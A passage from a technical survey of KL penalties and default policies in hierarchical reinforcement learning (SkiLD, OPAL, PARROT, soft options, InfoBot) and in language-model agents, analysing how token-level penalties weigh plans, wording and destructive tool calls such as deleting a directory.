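This is a geometric average, which gives low probability to any skill that is rare under either default. Suppose there are only two skills and D(s) is 0.5. If the demonstrations use one of them 90% of the time and the general recordings use it 1% of the time, the combined default gives it a probability of 0.23. An ordinary average would give it 0.455. Where the classifier is uncertain, the KL penalty therefore still discourages skills that are rare in the general recordings, even if the demonstrations use them often.

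In a maze with five demonstrations, SkiLD found the relevant skills quickly, while SPiRL solved the task only occasionally and after much more practice. SkiLD was also faster on a kitchen task with 20 demonstrations and an office-cleaning task with 50. When the researchers used the demonstration default everywhere in the kitchen, the agent failed because it followed the default in states where the default was unreliable.

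They also compared two kitchen tasks to test how closely the recordings must resemble the new task. Demonstrations added little on the task that matched the recordings well. On the other task, SPiRL struggled because it couldn't both earn the reward and stay close to its default, while SkiLD learned more reliably. Demonstrations can thus help an agent find skills that its general default rarely uses, but they can't add movements that the frozen low-level policy can't produce.

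Even a skill that the recordings contain can be the wrong length for a task. *CEIP* (2022) tests SkiLD, as a comparison, on a reaching task with 40-step episodes. Ten-step skills were too long because they would have left the agent only four choices per episode, so the researchers changed the configuration.

### OPAL: skills for learning without practice

*OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to learn a task from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out. It uses ten-step skills, called primitives, and a z of eight numbers. The encoder takes both the states and the actions of a recorded piece as input. As in SkiLD, the low-level policy receives the current state as well as z.

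The default over z receives the first state of the piece. While the agent learns the skills, a KL penalty keeps the encoder's distribution close to this default, so the encoder can't simply give every recording its own code. The penalty doesn't apply when the agent later learns a task. The high-level policy then trains with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for choices poorly supported by the recordings. These lower estimates, rather than a KL penalty on its choices, keep the agent near the data.

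The table gives percentage success rates averaged over four training runs. In the maze tasks, a simulated four-legged ant must reach the opposite corner using recordings of undirected walking.

| Task | CQL with single actions | CQL with OPAL | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.7 | 81.1 | 8.0 |
| Large maze | 14.9 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen, undirected recordings | 52.4 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
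| Kitchen, partly directed recordings | 50.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 |

When the researchers shortened the skills to a single step, the advantage over ordinary CQL disappeared, so most of the benefit came from the skills' duration rather than from replacing the robot's original commands with z.

Ajay and colleagues also bound the reward that an agent can lose by restricting itself to the learned skills. The bound is proportional to

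1 / [(1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)].

With γ = 0.99, lengthening the skills from one step to ten reduces the factor 1/(1 − γ^H) from 100 to about 10.5. But longer skills are harder to encode, and another term in the bound grows with the encoding error. The bound also grows with the average total variation distance between the policies that produced the recordings and the optimal policy for the task. If the recordings contain nothing resembling the optimal movements, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

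Skills learned from recordings of one task can help an agent learn others. In one study, researchers learned five-step skills from expert recordings of a single pick-and-place task, then used reinforcement learning to train one agent on ten manipulation tasks at once. It succeeded 70.1% of the time, compared with 15.2% for an agent trained by the same algorithm without the skills. On fifty tasks, the rates were 45.3% and 5.1%. The skills did not take the state as input, which made them easier to use in unfamiliar settings.

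Suitable skills were not always enough. An agent that practised in the large ant maze succeeded 81.5% of the time when it received frequent rewards for progress, but never when it received a reward only at the goal.

### PARROT: keeping every action available

In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a default policy on successful attempts at many earlier manipulation tasks, to speed up learning on new tasks without preventing the agent from trying unfamiliar behaviour. Each z lasts for a single step, and an invertible network turns it and the current camera image into one action. Random values of z produce actions like those in the successful attempts.

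Because the network is invertible, each action also corresponds to exactly one z. A high-level policy that chooses z can therefore reach any action, unlike a policy restricted to a fixed set of ten-step skills. The one-to-one mapping makes the divergence over z equal to the divergence over actions.

An unfamiliar action remains possible, but it may require an extreme value of z, which will be heavily penalized if training penalizes departures from the usual distribution of z. PARROT outperformed earlier methods on tasks with camera images and sparse rewards. Because each z covers only one step, it doesn't by itself reduce the penalty for continuing a behavior over several steps, although the camera image may give the default policy information about what the robot is in the middle of doing.

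### Options and the cost of switching

A fixed skill length is inconvenient when a task requires the agent to switch at the right moment. An option solves this with a termination rule. Igl, Gambardella and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask Soft Option Learning*, express the rule as a variable b, which is 1 if the current option stops and 0 if it continues. At each step, the agent

- draws b from a termination policy π^T, given the state and the previous option,
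- keeps the previous option if b is 0, or draws a new z from π^H if b is 1,
- draws a primitive action from π^L, given the state and z.

The default has the same parts, so the chain rule for two levels extends to three:

KL(π^T‖π0^T) + KL(π^H‖π0^H) + KL(π^L‖π0^L).

The middle term is zero whenever the option continues, since both the policy and the default then keep the same z. When an option stops, the default chooses among the m options with equal probability. The low-level default is a shared version of each option, learned from several tasks. Each task has its own copy of the option, which is penalized for departing from the shared version.

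The termination default is fixed while the agent learns its options. In one experiment, the default continues an option with probability 0.95 at each step, so options would last 20 steps on average under it. The termination term is −log 0.05 = 3.00 nats for a policy that stops with certainty and −log 0.95 = 0.05 nats for one that continues with certainty. With the experiment's penalty weight of 0.2, stopping reduces the regularized reward by 0.60 and continuing reduces it by 0.01.

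Choosing one of two options with certainty would add another 0.69 nats, or 0.14 in reward. The researchers left this term out of the reward in their experiments and used an entropy bonus on the choice of option instead. The termination penalty still makes switching worthwhile only when the expected gain is large enough. It applies even if the agent stops an option and then chooses it again. Continuing an option also carries a small penalty, which adds up to about 2.5 nats if the agent never stops during a 50-step episode.

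For new tasks, the method can learn a termination default from earlier tasks by fitting it to the probability that the high-level policy would change options if it had the chance. The penalty for switching is then small where switching was common before. If the default stops an option 90% of the time after a taxi picks up its passenger, stopping there adds 0.11 nats to the penalty and continuing adds 2.30.

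Giving each task its own copy of each option also helps agents learn different skills. Suppose two options both lead to place A, while some tasks require place B. If all tasks share the same options, redirecting one option to B hurts performance on every task that uses it to reach A. With separate copies, the agent can redirect the option only in tasks that require B. The option then differs between tasks, so using it incurs a larger low-level penalty. In tasks that require A, the agent starts to favor the other option, and the redirected option can specialize in B.

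Igl and colleagues tested this on tasks with two marked places, only one of which gave a reward. MLSH, an earlier method that uses the same options for every task, learned two options that led to the same place and achieved about half the optimal return on new tasks. Soft options learned to reach both places. The comparison uses only two runs of MLSH and five of the new method, and MLSH ran with fewer parallel environments than in its original experiments.

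The researchers also trained agents on a grid where a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger. The starting points varied, so an option had to run for different lengths of time before the pickup. The learned options led to the four possible pickup and drop-off places and stopped at sensible moments. When the actions were compass directions, Distral did equally well if its default policy received the last action, because a taxi that has just driven north will probably continue north. When the researchers changed the actions to "turn" and "drive forward", the last action was no longer much help in predicting the destination, and this version of Distral did worse than the learned options.

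In a further test, the pickup and drop-off places were one cell away from their training positions, so none of the old options led to the right place. Agents restricted to the old options couldn't solve the tasks. Agents that also had primitive actions eventually succeeded, but they learned more slowly than an agent that started from scratch. Soft options could adapt to the change, and agents using them learned much faster than the agent that started from scratch on a large grid. On a small grid, where exploration was easy, they did about as well as that agent.

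When the places moved by two cells, soft options were no longer competitive on the small grid, but they remained competitive on the large one if the penalty weight was low enough. An old skill can therefore help with a new task that it doesn't solve, if it leads to roughly the right region and the penalty is weak enough for the skill to change.

### Sub-goals and distance rewards

Tirumala and colleagues argue that many designs in hierarchical reinforcement learning follow from particular choices of default policy. For example, a suitable default can turn part of the KL penalty into a reward for getting close to a sub-goal.

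Suppose the high-level policy picks a position z, and the robot then has k steps to reach it. The default works in the opposite order. The robot first moves according to π0^L(a|x), without a sub-goal, and reaches some state s_k. A label z for that state is then drawn from a Gaussian centred on s_k, with variance σ² in each of d dimensions.

The policy and the default both give a probability to each combination of movements and label. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio, as before, which leaves a divergence of

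E [ log π^H(z|x_0) + Σ_t log (π^L(a_t|z,x_t) / π0^L(a_t|x_t)) + ‖z − s_k‖²/(2σ²) ] + (d/2) log(2πσ²).

The squared distance comes from the logarithm of the bell curve, and the final term is a constant. Subtracting α times this divergence from the reward therefore gives the robot an internal reward of

−α ‖z − s_k‖² / (2σ²).

If σ is half a metre and α is 0.5, ending one metre from the sub-goal adds 2 nats and reduces the total reward by 1, while ending two metres away adds 8 nats and reduces it by 4. If the default draws a label at every step, the robot also gets a distance reward at every step, which is closer to how sub-goal methods are usually designed.

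The default doesn't favour any particular sub-goal. Averaging log π^H gives the negative entropy of the high-level policy, so that part of the objective encourages varied sub-goals. The other part penalizes the distance between the place the high level chooses and the place the robot reaches, which keeps the meaning of z fixed. Two skills can swap names without changing what the robot does, but a sub-goal at the left door incurs a penalty whenever the robot ends up at the right one.

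The high-level policy can also reduce the distance by choosing sub-goals that the robot would have reached anyway, such as its current position. The task reward has to make more ambitious sub-goals worthwhile.

### InfoBot: a price on goal information

*InfoBot* (2019) uses a latent action to limit how much the agent's behaviour depends on its goal. An encoder receives the state s and the goal g and produces z, and the agent then acts on the state and z. According to Salter and colleagues, the default over z receives no input at all. The penalty is

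α KL(π^H(z|s,g)‖π0^H(z)).

On average, this divergence is at least as large as the information about the goal that passes through z into the action. InfoBot is trained to earn reward, whereas a standard information bottleneck is trained to predict a target.

At a fork, the latent action z must carry information about the goal for the robot to deliver every parcel correctly. Halfway down a corridor, the robot should walk on regardless of its goal, so z doesn't need to carry any. Igl and colleagues describe this difference as a way to find decision states, where the action depends on the goal. InfoBot uses such information to guide exploration on new tasks.

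The agent samples a new z at each step, so the penalty can count the same information more than once, as with any default policy that has no memory. InfoBot's penalty therefore encourages behaviour that rarely depends on the goal, while SPiRL's encourages skills that are common in recordings.

### From recorded skills to language-model defaults

Most later work built on SPiRL's separation between learning skills and choosing them. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes several examples. ASPiRe learns different skill defaults from different datasets and adjusts their weights, so it doesn't treat all the data as equally relevant. SkiMo learns to predict the outcomes of whole skills so that the agent can plan with them.

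Language models can also supply defaults for robots. In *LaGO*, Liu, Huang and Wu (2026) adapted Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to control tasks. They trained small networks to convert states and actions into inputs for the model, and another to convert its internal output into actions. The resulting default learned from expert demonstrations. They then froze it and used it to guide a much smaller policy, with about 57,000 parameters, as that policy practised the tasks.

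Despite its name, Latent Action Guidance for Online Reinforcement Learning applies its penalty to primitive actions, and it applies the default separately at each step. For continuous actions, the penalty is equivalent to KL(π0‖π), the same reversed order that Moskovitz and colleagues analysed. For discrete actions, it rewards the policy for giving high probability to the default's predicted action.

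Liu and colleagues compared this with the same learning algorithm without a default policy. The table shows success rates (%) on CLEVR-Robot, where an agent arranges five balls, and Meta-World, where a robot arm handles doors, drawers and other objects.

| Tasks | CLEVR-Robot, no default | CLEVR-Robot, LaGO | Meta-World, no default | Meta-World, LaGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the demonstrations | 23.0 | 41.3 | 2.3 | 23.3 |
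| Unseen, easier | 13.8 | 14.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Unseen, harder | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

The default policy helped most on tasks the demonstrations covered. It also helped on the harder unseen tasks, although the agent still failed most of the time. The improvement on the easier unseen CLEVR-Robot tasks was smaller than the reported variation. The agent without a default policy also lacked the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language model's earlier training.

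On Meta-World, the frozen default, a large model, performed better by itself than the much smaller policy it guided. The penalty therefore transferred only some of the large model's ability. A default based on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, gave worse results, and on some tasks the agent did worse with it than with no default.

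## What a token-level penalty charges for plans and tool calls

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is a primitive action and the text so far is the history. Developers usually compute the KL penalty on each token, although they often care more about larger choices, such as which plan an agent follows or which tool it calls.

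### From tokens to whole outputs

Let x be the history and y the output that follows it, including the token that marks its end. To compute the penalty, the training program samples y from the policy, runs it through the reference model, and adds up the log-ratios of the token probabilities. As with a robot's steps, the sum is the log-ratio for the whole output, log [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]. Its average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole outputs, or the output KL. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, add that the probabilities must include the choice to end the output. Otherwise a model could learn to stop early without penalty.

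An episode usually has several turns. A turn is the output an agent produces between two observations, and it may contain a tool call. The undiscounted KL for the episode is the sum of the output KLs of its turns, averaged over the histories that the policy reaches.

The log-ratio of a single sample can be negative. Suppose training raises the probability of a token from 0.01 to 0.9. The log-ratio is 4.50 nats when the token is sampled, which happens nine times in ten, and −2.29 otherwise, for an average of 3.82. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that compares the rewards of several outputs for the same question, uses a different expression for the per-token penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This expression is never negative.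 In the example, it is 3.51 when the token is sampled and 6.61 otherwise, which also averages 3.82.

The two expressions can still train a model differently. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward also penalizes each token for the divergence that follows it. Differentiating r − log r − 1 at each sampled token instead leaves out that later divergence. The derivative is (1 − r) times the gradient of log π, and its average over the policy's choices is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the reversed order that Moskovitz and colleagues analysed.

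### Text that a tool returns

When an agent calls a search engine, the results become part of its context. The penalty should leave out the tokens in these results, even though both models could assign them probabilities. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that such tokens enter the history but are not actions of the policy. Mu and colleagues likewise treat tool results as part of the environment's transitions. The probability of a search result given a query is the same whichever model wrote the query, so it cancels in the ratio, as the physics of the robot's building did.

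If the program included these tokens by mistake, the extra term would no longer be a divergence. Let P be the true distribution of the tool's text. The average log-ratio over that text is

KL(P‖π0) − KL(P‖π),

which is positive when the policy predicts the text better than the reference model does. The penalty would therefore discourage the model from learning what web pages look like. If the policy predicted each token of a 2,000-token page 0.01 nats better, the mistake would add 20 nats for text that the model never wrote.

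Tool results still affect the penalty indirectly, because both models receive them before the next turn. If an error message makes the reference model likely to try again, trying again adds little to the penalty. Mu and colleagues also count every further call to the trained model as a new decision, including calls that check an earlier answer. The penalty should include the tokens from such a call, but not the result of a check by fixed code, which is part of the environment.

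### Grouping outputs by the action they cause

The program around an agent, which Mu and colleagues call its harness, presents the task to the model, reads its output and carries out the requested operation. Different outputs can lead to the same operation. For example, a query may do the same thing whether it is written as a JSON object or a function call.

Let u be the decoded action, meaning the operation that the harness carries out, including its arguments. Its probability is the sum over all outputs that the harness decodes to u:

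π(u|x) = Σ_{y decoded to u} π(y|x).

The chain rule then splits the output KL into two parts:

KL(π(y|x)‖π0(y|x)) = KL(π(u|x)‖π0(u|x)) + Σ_u π(u|x) KL(π(y|u,x)‖π0(y|u,x)).

The first part compares how often the models choose each action. The second compares their wording for a given action. Wording here means everything that doesn't change the operation, including explanations and any reasoning before the call. Outputs that the harness can't parse need their own action, such as "failed call", because dropping them would change the policy being measured.

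Under certain conditions, the wording term is zero at the optimum. All outputs that decode to the same action must earn the same reward, lead to the same distribution of next states and have the same discount. A change of wording then adds to the penalty without earning anything, so the best policy keeps the reference model's wording for each action:

π*(y|x) = π*(u|x) π0(y|u,x), where π*(u|x) ∝ π0(u|x) exp(Q(x,u)/β).

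Here β is the penalty weight, written α in earlier sections. At this optimum, the output KL equals the KL over decoded actions, so a token-level penalty effectively penalizes only the choice of action.

A reward that depends on particular tokens violates these conditions. For example, if a reward model gives 0.05 more to answers that open with a compliment, and β is 0.02, the optimal policy's odds of opening with a compliment rise by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12.

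Discounting by length also favours the shorter of two equally good wordings. Suppose a task earns a reward of 1 at the end of the output and the discount factor is 0.999 per token. The reward is then worth 0.905 after a 100-token wording and 0.819 after a 200-token one. If the first token determines which wording the model uses, the optimal odds shift towards the shorter one by a factor of about 74.

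Wording also matters if it stays in the context. Many agents read their own earlier explanations at later turns, so two outputs with the same tool call but different explanations can lead to different states and different later behaviour.

Mu and colleagues derive the result for exact optima. Their main experiments don't test the wording term, because the model chose from a menu of web actions, each with a one-token code, which left almost no wording to vary.

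### A destructive call and a change of style

Consider a coding agent that can delete a directory. The reference model does so with probability 0.01 in a certain situation, and training raises this to 0.9. The KL over decoded actions is

0.9 log(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.99) = 3.82 nats.

At β = 0.02, this reduces the penalized return by 0.076. Suppose training instead changes the agent's style by 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens, which is about the effect of raising one of two equally likely words to a probability of 66 per cent at each token. The total is 10 nats, which reduces the return by 0.20, so the harmless change incurs 2.6 times the penalty of the destructive one.

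Raising the probability of deletion from 0.01 to 0.9 increases its log-odds by log 9 + log 99 = 6.79. The optimal policy therefore deletes the directory 90 per cent of the time if deletion earns 6.79 × 0.02 = 0.136 more reward than the alternatives. If each completed task earns a reward of 1, deletion would need to raise the completion rate by about 14 percentage points.

The large penalty on style doesn't reduce the penalty on deletion, since the two are added together. At the optimum, a change of style that earns no reward wouldn't occur. The imbalance matters more when someone uses the total as a measure of safety. If both changes occur, the output KL rises from 10 to 13.8 nats, which could be mistaken for a little more stylistic drift. A program that adjusts the penalty weight to hold the total at a target, as SPiRL does for skills, would also respond mostly to style.

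The penalty for a tool call also depends on the harness. If the instructions mention deletion and this raises the reference model's probability of the call to 0.3, raising the policy's probability to 0.9 adds only 0.79 nats. Mu and colleagues observed a related effect in their web agent. One of their six harnesses only added instructions to the prompt, and in three cases switching to it raised the best achievable penalized return. They attribute this to the instructions changing the reference model's action probabilities. After further training, the agent did better in all three cases than it had under its old harness.

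A model's own choices can change in the same way. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields in the web agent's observations, the agent's most probable action changed in 52 per cent of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 per cent. They kept the rewards and the reference probabilities for each action fixed, so the best policy didn't change. A low KL under the training harness therefore doesn't guarantee the same tool use under a different harness.

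### Plans before tool calls

Agents often write a plan before they call a tool, and this affects where the divergence appears in the output. Suppose the reference model plans to delete the directory in 1 per cent of outputs and otherwise plans to list its files. It always deletes the directory after planning to delete it, but only once in 10,000 times after planning to list the files.

| How the policy reaches 90% deletions | KL in the plan | KL at the tool call | Total |
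|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to delete 90% of the time, then acts as the reference would | 3.82 | 0 | 3.82 |
| Plans as the reference would, but usually deletes anyway | 0 | 7.87 | 7.87 |

In the first row, all the divergence comes from the tokens that introduced the plan. The tool call adds none because the reference model, given the same plan, is just as likely to delete the directory. Someone who looked only at the probability of the tool's name would find no change, although deletions had become 90 times as common.

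The second row has about twice the penalty because the call contradicts the plan. A token-level penalty favours plans that match the agent's actions if the reference model's plans matched its own actions. But this preference is weak when β is small. At β = 0.02, the rows differ by 0.08 in reward.

### The argument from length

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, argue that the penalty constrains what a model writes much more than what it decides. They divide a reasoning model's behaviour into two functions of the same network. The sampling policy writes a candidate answer with its reasoning, and the decision policy then chooses to stop or try again. If attempt k has L_k tokens and each decision has one, the penalty for T attempts contains

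Σ_k L_k terms for sampling and T terms for decisions.

With several hundred tokens per attempt, the sampling terms dominate, but the reward multiplies the gradients of both functions by the same number. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can improve a model's decisions while the penalty keeps its writing close to the reference.

The estimate assumes that a typical token in a long answer changes as much as a typical decision. In the deletion example, the decision has a log-ratio of 4.50, while the 200 style tokens average 0.05 each. The style change still gives the larger total, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of 200. If only a decision changed, the surrounding text would incur no penalty.

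The assumption that decisions take one token is also doubtful. In the experiments, the researchers identified decisions to try again by several-token phrases such as "Let me recompute". The number of tokens may not matter much if the first word makes the rest of the phrase predictable, since most of the divergence then falls on that word. But a model can also reach a decision gradually while it reasons, as in the planning example.

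The penalty on later tokens also affects earlier decisions. In the theorem, the value of trying again includes the expected penalty of the next attempt. If that attempt has 200 tokens with a style shift of 0.05 nats each, trying again reduces the penalized return by another 0.20 at β = 0.02. The penalty on writing can thus discourage a model from correcting itself, even if that decision has the same probability under both models.

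A numerical example in the paper's appendix, meant to illustrate the imbalance, contains an error. A model answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 56 or 54, each assumed to be eight tokens long. The calculation multiplies the log-ratio for the whole answer by eight, but by the chain rule that log-ratio is already the sum over the answer's tokens.

The table gives the size of the penalty's gradient for the one trajectory the researchers work through. The last column counts each answer's log-ratio once and leaves their other numbers unchanged.

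| What the parameter controls | Published gradient | Without the extra factor of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the model writes | 0.186 | 0.003 |
| Whether it retries after a wrong answer | 0.079 | 0.021 |
| Whether it stops after a correct answer | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The gradient for writing is no longer the largest. A length imbalance can still arise when many tokens change separately, but that doesn't happen in this example.

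The paper's main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested it on other sizes. Reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised training on examples that included retries. With 100 problems of each size, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 90 per cent of three-digit by six-digit problems and 34 per cent of three-digit by nine-digit ones, compared with 49 and 0 per cent for the supervised model. On hard problems, it still rejected about half of its wrong answers, while the supervised model almost stopped rejecting its own.

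This is evidence that the two kinds of training produce different decisions, but not that the KL penalty causes the difference. The researchers never varied the penalty, and its weight was 0.001, so a KL of 10 nats would reduce the return by only 0.01. They also put the penalty in the loss, whereas the theorem subtracts it from the reward.

### Change in a short answer

Ye and colleagues make a similar argument about final answers. They study training without known solutions, in which a model answers each question several times and gets a reward whenever it gives the majority answer. Such training can collapse, with the model giving the same answer to every question.

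A lemma in their appendix states that a token-level penalty favours changes in the short answer over changes in the long reasoning. In the proof, this follows because the reward depends only on the answer, and changing the reasoning adds a penalty at many more tokens than changing the answer does.

The number of tokens isn't enough to settle this, because a change at one token can be large. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain adds as much to the penalty as a 0.05-nat change at 276 tokens. In general, the smallest output KL for a policy that always gives answer k is

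−log π0(k|x),

and a policy reaches it by sampling from the reference model's outputs that end in k. This usually changes the reasoning as well. If the policy keeps the reference model's reasoning and changes only the final answer, the KL is

Σ_r π0(r|x) [−log π0(k|r,x)],

where r is the reasoning. Because −log is a convex function, the second quantity can never be smaller than the first.

Suppose the reference model uses each of two methods half the time. One leads to answer k with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Training the model to always answer k adds 2.31 nats of KL if it still uses each method half the time. The smallest possible KL is 0.69 nats, which requires using the first method 99 per cent of the time. The exact penalty is therefore lower here when the reasoning changes too, contrary to the lemma.

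Under majority voting, however, KL rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. In a longer run, accuracy fell almost to zero while the overall KL remained low, so a low total KL doesn't rule out a complete failure in a small part of the output.

The way the reward trains a shared network is a more likely cause than the form of the penalty. Ye and colleagues show that rewarding a common answer to one question can make the same answer more likely for other questions. That answer is then in the majority more often, so it is rewarded more often. At their penalty weight of 0.005, even 4.6 nats would reduce the return by only 0.023, which does little to counter this feedback.

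Their solution masks the reward's gradient on the answer tokens, so the reward trains only the reasoning and the surrounding format. The KL penalty still applies to the whole output. In tests on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, the full method was stable, while versions without the mask collapsed. Its average benchmark scores on the three models were 35.2, 31.2 and 43.3, compared with 34.2, 30.7 and 42.2 for the best checkpoints without the mask.

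When the researchers gave answer tokens 25 per cent of the usual reward gradient, training closely matched the fully masked version. At 50 per cent, accuracy gradually declined, and at 75 per cent, it quickly collapsed. This is direct evidence that treating a short part of the output differently can change the result, although the experiment varied the reward gradient and not the penalty.

### Limits on turns and on tokens

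Ren and colleagues compare turns and tokens in a different part of training. They measure how far the updated policy diverges from the policy that gathered the latest data, as trust-region methods do, rather than from a frozen reference model.

Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, T + 1 the number of turns and J the expected return. Let d_turn be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over complete outputs. If S is the improvement estimated from the old policy's data, their turn-level bound is

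J(π′) − J(π) ≥ S − 2A T(T + 1) d_turn²,

where A is the largest advantage, meaning the largest amount by which one output can change the expected return. An estimate built from separate tokens has a further problem. It uses beginnings of outputs written by the old policy, although the new policy will write different ones. For outputs of up to L tokens, the bound must then subtract an additional

2A′(T + 1) L(L − 1) d_token²,

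where A′ and d_token are the corresponding quantities for single tokens.

By the chain rule, if the KL at every token is at most δ, the KL for a turn of up to L tokens is at most Lδ. Suppose an agent has ten turns of up to 200 tokens, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and an update may change the policy by at most 0.001 nats of KL per turn. The turn-level bound subtracts 0.09 from the estimated improvement, while the token-level bound has an additional penalty term of 1.99. Since the return can't rise by more than 1, the token-level bound can't guarantee any improvement.

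These are worst-case guarantees, and the larger deduction doesn't mean token-level training must fail. The deduction also doesn't affect the reference-model penalty, which is the same whether the program sums it by token or by turn.

The scale affects the importance ratio, which is the updated policy's probability for sampled text divided by the old policy's. Algorithms often limit how far this ratio can move an update. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.1 per cent more likely, every token's ratio is only 1.001, but the ratio for the turn is 1.22. A limit of 1.2 would therefore stop a further increase if applied to the whole turn, but would have no effect if applied to each token.

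Ren and colleagues compared turn-level and token-level ratios on agents that search the web, use tools and automate tasks. Turn-level ratios gave higher scores on all nine measures for both the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model succeeded on the first attempt 48.1 per cent of the time with turn-level ratios and 45.7 per cent with token-level ratios. The larger model's rates were 50.3 and 48.3 per cent. The researchers trained each method once per model size and chose the best checkpoint from each run, so some of these differences may come from chance. The results support using the turn as a unit for updating agents, but the researchers didn't test a penalty on tool choice.

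### Averages, caps and tokenization

Training programs don't always add up the token penalties as the derivation requires. The table shows how the method of combining them affects the two changes in the coding agent, for a 200-token output in which the choice to delete is made at one token and β is 0.02.

| How the program combines tokens | Penalty for the deletion change | Penalty for the style change |
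|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| Average over tokens | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| Largest token only | 0.076 | 0.0010 |
| Sum, with ten times the weight on the deletion token | 0.764 | 0.200 |

Averaging divides both penalties by 200 and leaves their ratio unchanged. It also lets the agent dilute the penalty by adding tokens that follow the reference model exactly. With another 800 such tokens, the average for the deletion change falls to a fifth of its value, while the sum stays the same. The effective weight of an averaged penalty therefore depends on the output's length, and the average no longer equals the output KL.

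If the program also averages the reward's gradient over the same tokens, reward and penalty keep their balance within each output, but each token in a short output influences training more than one in a long output. The same β can therefore have different effects in two training programs.

A limit on each token's divergence restricts a decision made at one token more than a limit on the whole output does. If no token may diverge from the reference by more than 0.005 nats, the probability of a deletion decided at one token can rise from 1 per cent to only about 2.1 per cent. A limit of 1 nat on a whole 200-token output allows the same total divergence, but the probability could rise to about 36 per cent if the rest of the text stayed the same. The agent could still get round the token limit by shifting its plan slightly at many tokens, so the token limit only guarantees that the probability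 stays below about 36 per cent.

How a tokenizer splits text affects per-token averages and limits, but not the sum for a given choice. Suppose the tool name "delete_directory" is one token that adds 3.82 nats to the penalty. If the tokenizer instead splits the name in two, and both models always complete it after "delete", the first token adds 3.82 nats and the second adds none, so the sum stays the same while the average over the name halves.

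Some text has several possible tokenizations. By the chain rule, the KL over token sequences is the KL over visible text plus the average KL over ways of splitting that text. A model could therefore incur a penalty for splitting words differently from the reference model, even though a reader would see no change. If the policy and the reference model use different tokenizers, their token probabilities don't correspond, so the program has to compare the probabilities of longer pieces of text instead.

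### Heavier penalties on tool choice

One possible remedy is to give tokens in tool calls a larger weight than ordinary text. This is easy to implement when the harness uses a fixed format, and it would discourage calls that contradict the agent's plan. But it doesn't help when the change has already taken place in the plan, as in the planning example, because the divergence at the tool call is then zero and a larger weight has no effect.

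A separate term for the decoded action avoids this problem. With an additional weight β_u, the total penalty is

(β + β_u) KL(π(u|x)‖π0(u|x)) + β × (average KL over wording).

When the conditions for unchanged wording hold, the optimal odds of an action depend on its value divided by β + β_u. A combined weight of about 0.147 would raise the advantage needed for the agent to delete the directory 90 per cent of the time from 0.136 to 1, and the weight on wording could stay at 0.02.

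Such a term would also discourage useful changes in tool use. In Fan and colleagues' computer-use experiments, a bonus for tool calls had no effect while the penalty kept the model close to its base version. Developers could limit the side effects by applying the penalty only to the choice between destructive and other actions. Raising the probability of a destructive action from 0.01 to 0.9 would still add 3.82 nats, while switching between harmless tools would add nothing. Dropping the destructive action would add only 0.01 nats. However, with categories this broad, the penalty wouldn't reflect a change in which directory the agent deletes.

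Computing the term is harder than weighting tokens because an action's probability is a sum over every plan and wording that leads to it. Mu and colleagues estimate similar quantities by sampling several outputs in the same situation and counting the decoded actions. For coding agents, they group outputs into categories such as inspecting files, modifying them and running commands. They compare a model with an optimal policy or a stronger model, but the same counts could be used to compare it with a reference model.

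Counting works poorly for rare actions. If the reference model deletes a directory in 1 per cent of its outputs, a sample of 100 outputs contains no deletion 37 per cent of the time. The estimated penalty then depends on the probability the program assigns to an action missing from the sample. For an action with a probability of one in a million, ordinary sampling would be impractical.

The experiments in these papers don't test either remedy. Ye and colleagues change the reward's weight on answer tokens, Zhao and colleagues keep the KL weight fixed, and Ren and colleagues train without a reference-model penalty. A direct test would train the same agent several times, varying the penalty weight on tool choice but not on wording, and count destructive and useful calls on new tasks.

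## Language-model agents with separate planning and acting levels

Some language-model agents write their plans and actions in separate fields, and others use separate networks for planning and acting. In both cases, the training program can distinguish the two levels, so each level could have its own default policy and penalty weight.

### HiPER: sub-goals and actions from one model

To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, a household agent has to find the cup, wash it and carry it to the cabinet, and each stage takes several turns. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to make such stages explicit. At every turn, the model writes three fields in a fixed order: whether it keeps or switches its sub-goal, the current sub-goal in a few words, and an action.

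This is an option policy with a termination rule, but the options are phrases that the model makes up, not a fixed set. Let q be the decision to keep or switch, o the sub-goal and a the action. By the chain rule, the KL for one turn has three parts:

KL_turn = KL(q) + E[KL(o|q)] + E[KL(a|q,o)].

HiPER assigns credit separately to these three decisions. For a sub-goal, the training program compares the rewards that follow with the return expected at the moment of choosing. For an action, it adds the rewards up to the next switch to the return expected from there, and subtracts the return expected under the current sub-goal. For the decision to switch, it estimates the gain

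G = V^H(s) − V^L(s, o′),

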